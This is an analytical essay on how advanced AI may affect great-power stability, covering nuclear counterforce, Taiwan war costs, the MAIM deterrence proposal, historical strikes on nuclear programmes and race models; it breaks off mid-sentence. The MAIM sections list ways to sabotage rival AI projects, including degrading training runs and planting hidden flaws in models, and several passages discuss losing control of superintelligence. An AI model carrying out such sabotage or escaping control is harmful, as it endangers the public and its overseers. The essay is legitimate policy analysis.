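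Keir Lieber and Daryl Press predicted the end of mutual assured destruction in 2006, long before the current wave of AI, and according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they repeated the warning seventeen years later. They study counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. As Pimpale (2026) reports in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, they found in 2017 that missiles had become far more accurate than those of the Cold War. Accurate missiles can destroy silos with much smaller warheads and little fallout. Pimpale thinks a counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one of the moral barriers to launching it. However, greater accuracy doesn't help an attacker destroy submarines it can't find.

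Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that disarming strikes have been impossible because of cost, not physics. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could respond by building more missiles, but would have to pay the old prices.

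The saving looks smaller on his own figures. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work took another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, so rockets would cost about a third to a half as much as before. A tenfold saving would require AI to eliminate most of the production cost as well. Pimpale expects it to cut some of this, since engineers do part of the work and many components are expensive mainly because firms make so few of them. But in his illustration an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so even a tenfold saving on interceptors would only bring their price down to that of the missile.

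Speed is a more serious problem for Fearon's case. He relies on the threatened state to adapt, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that adapting can take a long time. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. If AI let a rival find the existing submarines within a year or two, new ones would come too late. Netting, decoys and faster lorries would take much less time, and Winter-Levy stresses that a state can use them without advanced AI of its own.

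The threatened state also has to know that it is in danger. It would notice thousands of new satellites, but Winter-Levy worries that it might not notice an AI that made better sense of intelligence the leading state was already collecting. As a partial precedent, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s better than most people realised, partly because the Soviets were slow to adapt, but it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy calls such periods windows of vulnerability and expects more of them if AI advances quickly. The attacker's forces would also need time to test the new system and plan around it.

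Experts also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Most academics who study the question think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would make little difference, because the other 10 percent would be devastating. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, a leader who already thought nuclear war was coming might order a strike even with no chance of destroying every weapon. Fearon considers a planned attack out of the blue unlikely and worries more about a crisis like this, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

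His case looks strong as long as AI leaves nuclear states several years to respond to each new threat, but it is much weaker if one state can gain a large lead in months and keep it secret.

### Protecting retaliation by building more weapons

Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds that a first strike would succeed without making one safe. The threatened state would then respond, and he accepts that the resulting arms race would be costly and could be dangerous. Russia seems to have already responded in much this way to American missile defence. It developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a warhead across an ocean, apparently in part because it worried about those defences and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them.

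This makes his argument awkward for anyone who hopes nuclear weapons will restrain both war and racing. He expects retaliation to remain possible because states will take countermeasures, many of which are new weapons. The peace he describes therefore depends partly on a continuing arms race, although scholars dispute whether the nuclear powers needed to race as hard as they did in the Cold War.

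Some countermeasures also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving missile lorries faster and giving junior officers the authority to launch in case an enemy cuts communications. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a weaker state losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI, with Dead Hand as a precedent.

A state might do all this in response to a threat that didn't exist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's nuclear forces could undermine deterrence. Karl Mueller, whose chapter follows Fearon's in the same volume, thinks that leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more than what it can do. According to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are trying to upgrade their nuclear arsenals and add AI to their command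 systems. The editorial attributes the upgrades to perceived gaps in deterrence generally, so they are not good evidence that fear of AI is already driving a nuclear build-up.

### What a war without nuclear weapons would cost

The economic argument for restraint doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. Ivan Bloch and Norman Angell made versions of it before the First World War, and today it is mostly about Taiwan. When Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war there would cost about $10 trillion, The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* concluded that even those most unhappy with the status quo had reason not to risk war.

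More recently, Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world GDP. China's economy would shrink by 11 percent, America's by 6.6 percent and South Korea's by 23 percent. The economists assumed a 40 percent loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars. Even a year-long Chinese blockade without a war would cost China 8.9 percent of its GDP and the United States 3.2 percent.

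Most of the damage comes from lost trade and a shortage of computer chips. The model assumes that the United States and China stop trading entirely, and that factories that need chips cut output in proportion to the supply. A war would cut production outside China by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for other goods that use chips. Firms with large stockpiles would lose less. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15 percent of its GDP.

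These figures leave out the worst possibilities. Bloomberg Economics assumed that nobody would use nuclear weapons, that neither great power would strike the other's homeland, and that the fighting would stay in the Asia-Pacific. Its estimate for the United States also excludes the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets. On the other hand, Bloomberg counted a full year of war for simplicity, though it considered a few months plausible.

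Estimates of the economic damage depend heavily on the method. *War with China* (2016), a RAND study by Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, estimated that a severe year-long conventional war would cut China's GDP by 25 to 35 percent and America's by 5 to 10 percent. Bloomberg's estimate for the United States falls within RAND's range, but its estimate for China is less than half of RAND's. Bloomberg's newer figures give Beijing less reason to expect that a war would hurt China far more than the United States.

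The losses would be enormous, but they may not deter a government that thinks the future balance of power is at stake. If winning a war permanently raised a country's output by 1 percent, the gain would make up for a one-off loss of 6.6 percent in about seven years. Leaders may also expect a much cheaper war than the economists do. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) reports an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that China plans for a quick win. According to Bloomberg, Beijing is holding back for now largely because an invasion might fail, which would be a catastrophe for a Communist Party that has staked its legitimacy on unification. If China's military keeps improving, that fear could fade even if the economic cost stays the same.

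### The chips that AI runs on

A war over Taiwan would threaten the supply of chips that AI depends on. Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the computing in AI data centres, according to Bloomberg Economics. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, supplies Nvidia and AMD and earns 70 percent of all revenue from making chips that other companies design. Missiles could damage TSMC's factories even if the factories weren't targets, and cyberattacks or a blockade could cut off their power and supplies. The resulting collapse in AI investment and share prices could push the American loss above the model's 6.6 percent.

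A government that expects to win the AI race therefore has a strong reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, but one that expects to lose might have less reason to. Bloomberg expects China to keep its own chips at home during a war, which would leave its manufacturers 30 percent short, a much smaller shortage than other countries would face. It also expects Huawei's self-sufficient supply chain to offer some protection. A war could thus narrow an American lead in AI, although it would do China great harm, and Bloomberg does not suggest that Beijing is reasoning this way.

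The world is also likely to become less dependent on Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that losing them would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026 but only about 1 million in 2030, as factories in the United States and Europe make more advanced chips. If those factories also supply AI data centres, the AI industry will have less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

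## The case that a threat of attack can deter a bid for AI dominance

Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep the winner of an AI race in check. Other strategists doubt this, and predict that rivals would attack the leading project before it could win. The best-known statement of this idea is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), arguing that no state will bid for dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

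"Superintelligence Strategy" presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as both a description and a policy. It argues that the great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily, and would have strong reasons to do so whatever their official doctrine. The policy is meant to make this situation less dangerous.

### Why a rival would not wait

If the state leading the race to superintelligence builds one and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could invent weapons faster than other states could counter them, and perhaps neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its power to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. Because a government that is losing the race faces a threat to its survival either way, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that government to act while the leader's project is still vulnerable.

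Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises from the leader would not change this. Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They also argue that a small lead could become decisive. If AI systems took over AI research completely, a process they call an intelligence recursion, the leading state might pull far ahead of rivals that had been only months behind.

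Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, which shows a rival the project's progress and weaknesses. Hackers or insiders could then quietly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds other steps, including hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and setting off nuclear explosions high above the United States that would burn out electronics across the continent.

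Hendrycks and Khoja think the great powers could easily take the steps on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Security at most AI companies is lax, the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A state could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and slow its AI work.

The result is stable only if rivals understand each other's escalation ladders and know roughly which activities would provoke an attack. They also have to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. MAIM can begin with only each state's own spies and hackers, but Hendrycks and Khoja say its more stable forms need inspections and enforcement. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to arrangements that are easier to verify.

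### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off that rests on second-strike capability. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attacker after the harm is done, whereas a rival's attack under MAIM would come before the AI project is finished, to prevent it from delivering dominance.

MAIM therefore requires each side's AI projects to be vulnerable to attack, whereas MAD requires each side's weapons to survive one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that peace held then because neither side could launch a successful first strike, while MAIM makes first strikes the normal way of keeping order.

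Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but think critics make too much of it. Their own comparison is with American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, which were meant to stop Iran from getting a weapon. Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford, both then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), object that a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a victim needs to know the culprit to retaliate, but the risk of sabotage can deter a government from pursuing a project whoever the saboteur might be.

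That reply works better for delay than for deterrence. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software bug, the project loses time, but its government learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. Even if the government suspects sabotage, it needs some idea of who is responsible before it can negotiate an end to the attacks.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Michael Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in March 2025 that a state might race even if it fully believed the threat, because it would lose its project whether it stopped or a rival sabotaged it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argued that a determined racer would lose little from an attack.

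This can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose a government values superintelligence at *V*, and sabotage would succeed with probability *s*. If it succeeds, the government also loses *L* on top of the project, perhaps in wrecked data centres or a wider conflict. Stopping voluntarily is worth *R*. Racing is then the better choice if

(1 − *s*)*V* − *sL* > *R*.

The critics in effect assume that *L* and *R* are close to zero. If both are zero, *V* is 100 and sabotage works 95 percent of the time, racing is still worth 5 and stopping is worth nothing. If sabotage would also leave the government 25 worse off, it should stop once the chance of sabotage is above 80 percent. If a deal would also give it 40 for stopping, that threshold falls to 48 percent.

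Hendrycks and Khoja reply along both lines. A racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and if it ignored every warning, its rivals would feel justified in taking harsher action. They also expect deterrence to lead to agreements that leave both sides better off than an all-out race. Even if MAIM didn't stop a determined racer, they argue, it could still be useful, because threats aimed specifically at an intelligence recursion might push the racer towards safer methods. In the calculation, a deal worth 40 discourages racing more than an extra loss of 25 does, so MAIM's success may depend heavily on what a state gets for stopping, though such a deal runs into the commitment problem again.

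The next difficulty is knowing when to attack, because AI improves a little at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is a definite event. Delaney points out that the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no people involved. They also say that red lines need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

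Crossing a red line on AI development would be less obvious than attacking a power grid. Everyone would recognise a national blackout as an attack, even if they disagreed about the proper response, but a company that lets AI do 90 percent of its research instead of 80 percent may not think it has acted against anyone. Exact red lines also have a drawback. As Mueller notes, a rival that knows where the line is can safely go right up to it.

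Rivals would also have to be able to see a bid for dominance under way. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Abecassis worries that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Delaney thinks Chinese spies could probably follow American technical progress, but he doubts that they could predict its effects. Many influential people in China are also sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see the progress but not be alarmed until it was too late.

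Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That seems right, and they propose inspections to reduce the danger. But without inspections, a doctrine of attacking threatening projects gives each side a reason to act on bad information. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

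### How much sabotage is enough

Mazarr also doubts that either power could carry out the threat. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney asks only whether attacks would delay the leader by six months. Computing power is very centralised at present. Saboteurs could also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make its owner afraid to use it for military planning. He accepts that a state could continue in hardened underground data centres or spread its training across many sites, but expects the switch to be slow and expensive.

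Mazarr and Delaney could both be right, because a rival may be able to delay a project without being able to destroy it. A delay of six months or a year might matter a great deal if the leader is only months ahead, because the rival could catch up. It would matter much less if the leader used the time to disperse its computers and resumed work where the rival could no longer reach them.

The most effective attacks are also the most dangerous. Nuclear weapons probably deter either power from bombing the other's whole AI industry, but Mueller is confident that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, not even the government that would decide how to respond. Attacks small enough to hide or deny may also do less damage. A saboteur therefore needs an attack harmful enough to slow the rival's project but not so harmful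 that it starts a war.

Delaney thinks escalating in steps could help with this. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. But the United States has heard many Chinese "final warnings" that China did not act on, and might take these attacks for a bluff. American leaders might also fear that giving in would look weak. China's warning could then lead to retaliation instead of talks.

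Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they come to understand superintelligence, and note that MAD, too, would have sounded absurd in 1930. Data centres have already become military targets in an ordinary war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But Iran was already under attack, and the data centres were not on American soil, so the bombing is weak evidence of whether China would strike first at sites in Virginia or Texas.

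Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to nearly destroy China's power. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. It would be 39 percent if each of his guesses were ten points higher, and 15 percent if each were ten points lower.

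Delaney's 25 percent is mostly an estimate of the chance that sabotage slows the race, which is not quite the chance that deterrence works. His second step requires attacks that do real damage, and those would happen only after the threat had failed to prevent the race. He does recognise that the United States might avoid visibly racing if it thought such attacks likely.

### When a preventive attack becomes likely

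Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the same danger without assuming that anyone adopts MAIM. They studied what drives states to preventive war and applied their findings to three AGI scenarios. The newsletter Import AI lists their four main variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The first three roughly match the terms in Fearon's condition for preventive war, and the fourth affects how much a state expects to gain from waiting.

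Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think change will be fast and whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead. Even so, Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

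MAIM relies on the state that is behind to threaten the state that is ahead. But a state that already has AGI may have more to lose than its rivals, more certainty about what AGI can do, and better weapons to attack with. If it used those weapons to sabotage its rivals, sabotage would help secure the dominance it was supposed to prevent.

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do, and those beliefs could mislead them. A government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible, or do nothing about a real danger because it didn't believe in it. Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, and then to steal the results and use them more effectively. In that case they would have no reason to attack the American project and good reasons to keep spying on it.

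He therefore advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Washington will find this difficult, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors and are heard far more on the subject than the government is. The advice also conflicts with MAIM. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work should raise China's concern about a race to superintelligence. A firmer belief in Beijing that losing the race means losing everything would make its threats more believable, but would also make it more likely to carry them out.

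Mueller uses Japan to show what can happen when a state finds peace intolerable. Its leaders attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results. Chinese leaders might feel the same desperation if they were about to lose the AI race decisively. So Mueller thinks the leading state should consider how attractive peace looks to its rival, as well as how much the rival would suffer for attacking. He suggests sharing some technology, being more open about AI projects, or deliberately leaving them exposed to attack. He thinks the last option would be hard in the United States, where several private companies own the data centres.

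### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1945

No state is known to have attacked another to keep it from building superintelligence, but governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two cases, the early Soviet programme and China's.

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some prominent people wanted to use that advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances build atomic weapons. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons until it tested a bomb in August 1949, and for several years after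 that it had few bombs and poor means of delivering them to American cities.

American leaders still held back. They had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and in 1949 a military review concluded that a full atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Preventive war also met moral objections. President Truman's advisers rejected it in NSC-68, their 1950 review of national strategy, partly because they thought most Americans would find it unacceptable. That year the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bomb sites in a week. Eisenhower mused about preventive war in 1953, but his government formally ruled it out in 1954, and the Soviet programme continued throughout.

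American intelligence had also misjudged the timing. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought it would most likely happen in mid-1953. Anyone using that estimate to plan a strike at the last safe moment would have been almost four years too late.

The United States was far stronger than China when it considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. China had no nuclear weapons and had fallen out with its Soviet ally. President Kennedy was so worried that he had his envoy Averell Harriman raise the subject with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage by agents from Taiwan, and other options. But a State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, and that an attack would only delay the bomb. In September 1964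 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. The bomb China tested the next month used enriched uranium instead of the plutonium American analysts had expected, so a raid based on their understanding of the programme might have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China in 1969. That March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of soldiers died in the fighting that followed. China had tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967 and could probably have hit some Soviet cities in the Far East with bombers or medium-range missiles, but its arsenal was small and exposed. In August, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union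 attacked China's nuclear sites. Soviet officials put similar questions to other governments, and the news soon reached Beijing.

China took the threat seriously. In September its premier, Zhou Enlai, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport. In October Chinese leaders left the capital for fear of a surprise attack and put their forces on alert, and border talks opened a few days later. It is still uncertain how seriously Moscow considered an attack. Moscow had to consider possible nuclear retaliation, a long ground war against a country of about 800 million people, and American opposition. The threat helped bring China into the border talks, but it didn't stop the nuclear programme. China carried out two nuclear tests that September.

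In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and was busy fighting Iran. Israel had probably already tried steps short of an air raid. Saboteurs blew up parts for the reactor in France in 1979, and in 1980 an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq was murdered in his Paris hotel room. But after the raid, Saddam Hussein secretly expanded Iraq's weapons programme, with thousands of staff and a new emphasis on enriching uranium. It continued until the Gulf War and the inspections that followed it in 1991. Israel had more lasting success in Syria, which never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

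Iran's nuclear programme survived years of sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of its uranium centrifuges around 2010, and assassins killed several of its scientists. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later with its heaviest conventional bombs. Both governments said they were preventing an Iranian bomb, and Iran looked unusually weak because Israel had recently damaged its air defences and weakened its allies in Lebanon. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar.

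The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. But Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much wider war on Iran, evidently because they still saw a danger after the 2025 strikes. It is too early to say whether the programme has ended for good.

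In these cases, leaders bombed only countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They also chose not to bomb some countries that lacked this ability, because they feared a conventional war, thought an attack would gain too little, or found it morally unacceptable. China and the United States could both retaliate, so the attacks on Osirak and Iran are weak evidence of whether one would bomb the other's data centres. The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 and Reagan's missile defence programme, which the Soviet Union never attacked, are closer comparisons, although China's arsenal was much weaker in 1969 than it is now.

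Ukraine's drone raid of June 2025 is a more recent exception to the rule that nuclear powers are safe from attacks on their most important weapons. Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones deep into Russia by lorry and used them to attack bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The two countries were already fighting a full-scale war, so Ukraine had much less to fear from escalation than China or the United States would have in peacetime. Still, the raid suggests that a fairly cheap attack can damage a nuclear power's strategic forces without causing a nuclear war.

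These cases are seriously biased as evidence about deterrence because they leave out any government that fear of attack stopped from starting a weapons programme. Such fear may partly explain why Libya gave up its programme in 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq, but Libya had also been negotiating for years to escape sanctions. Threats did little to stop the governments that were determined enough to start and continue. The Soviet Union, China, Iraq and Iran all kept going, and Iraq and Iran responded to attacks by hiding more of their work.

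Delaying a rival may matter more with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons, which favours MAIM. A state that gets the bomb a year or two late usually still gets most of the protection it offers. But if superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive advantage, the same delay could change who wins.

### Resilience instead of threats

Several RAND researchers think the great powers should prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI without threatening to attack each other over it. In Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep up in AI development, and spend heavily to make its infrastructure and society harder to damage. It would disperse, conceal and defend its data centres, which is nearly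 the opposite of what MAIM requires.

Mazarr can take this position because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. New drugs would still need trials and factories would still take years to build, so no state would suddenly become all-powerful. CNAS (2026) similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it before gaining wealth or power. If Mazarr and CNAS are right, a rival may never have to choose between attacking and submitting. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about an intelligence recursion, Mazarr's promises would come under pressure just when they mattered most, and the hardened data centres would make a dangerous project harder to stop.

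Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry and new ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. They take no position on how fast AI should advance. Their strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win it. It requires less cooperation from rivals than MAIM does, because a state can protect its own data centres without an agreement on red lines. Unlike MAIM, it is not designed to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage.

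The choice between MAIM and racing ahead affects how data centres should be built and protected. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM should build them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the tightest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is happening inside. In his view, those who want the United States to race ahead should harden data centres now and promise severe retaliation for any attack. He recommends research into verification in either case, because it would keep a deal possible.

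*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors want sabotage to be conditional, so that a state can avoid it by holding back, but in Root's game a state that holds back is sabotaged anyway.

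Root then added weapons that could upset the balance of power, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each made the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because players often cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other again. This may not hold if one side expects to win so completely that there will be no future dealings. Cooperation became possible only when he included dangers that would build up for both sides, such as AI spreading to other countries, being misused, or not doing what its makers intended.

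## The case that fear drives the race on

A government may go faster because it fears losing the race, even though supporters of MAIM expect fear of attack to hold it back. If defeat looks bad enough, rivals may race even when they know that racing endangers them both. One model implies that a bigger shared danger would not slow the race at all.

### How the security dilemma works with AI

Two states can get into a security dilemma even if neither wants a war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung explained why AI could make the dilemma worse. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles and aircraft, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. They may therefore disagree about which side is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win. A government might also enter a confrontation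 without knowing that its rival has already hacked its systems.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing to superintelligence: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. Fear of a rival's victory makes a loss of control more likely, because a government in a hurry has less time and money for safety. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who drew a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way about superintelligence might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

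They doubt, however, that a nuclear power would go to war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and they expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

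Leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it have little reason to expect an attack, so fear of war gives them little reason to slow down.

A security dilemma also needs two sides that feel threatened, and Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has even let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. This evidence is limited, since a secret project would leave few public signs. Rendall and colleagues still worry that American talk of a race could start one. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese leader who believed him would have good reason to speed up.

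### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and would have good reason to attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

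Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to beat them. The United States might keep the project secret, but rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or its rivals might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Rivals might also steal the technology instead of attacking, and the American project would then have helped them catch up.

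A government that is unsure whether superintelligence will be decisive may have reason to race but not to go to war. Suppose it would lose 100 units of welfare if a rival gained a decisive advantage. It could prevent this by giving up 5 units for an AI project or 50 for a war. The project is worthwhile if the government thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that superintelligence will be decisive, but the war is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 percent. Governments whose estimates fall in between will race without attacking each other. This may be the most likely way for fear to drive a race, because it doesn't require leaders to be sure that superintelligence will be decisive.

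### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too. The table compares their payoffs for two states, A and B, with those of a prisoner's dilemma that differs only in what a state gets by racing alone.

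| Outcome | Trust dilemma (A, B) | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both games, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. If it expects its rival to hold back, it should race in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing brings 12 and holding back brings 10, but not in the trust dilemma, where racing brings only 2. Katzke and Futerman rate a solo victory so low because the winner might still provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They also think that superintelligence would give a few people at home enough power to end democracy.

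Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could keep an agreement without perfect verification. With their numbers, holding back is the better choice as long as a state sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. But that figure depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, the state needs to be at least 86 percent confident that its rival will hold back. The higher figure fits better with the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage, since a state that held back alone would then be unable to resist its rival. Katzke and Futerman could answer that losing a race is about as bad as never entering it, but a state that enters has some chance of winning.

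Their example shows how a frightened state might reason. In it, if the United States builds superintelligence, it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. It therefore goes ahead. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent, the United States would hold back by the same reasoning.

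### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he first released in December 2025, leads to a bleaker conclusion. Two players are racing to deploy AGI, and the first to do so wins a prize worth *V* if the AI is safe. The probability that it is safe is π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Deploying also costs the winner *I*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two players can expect

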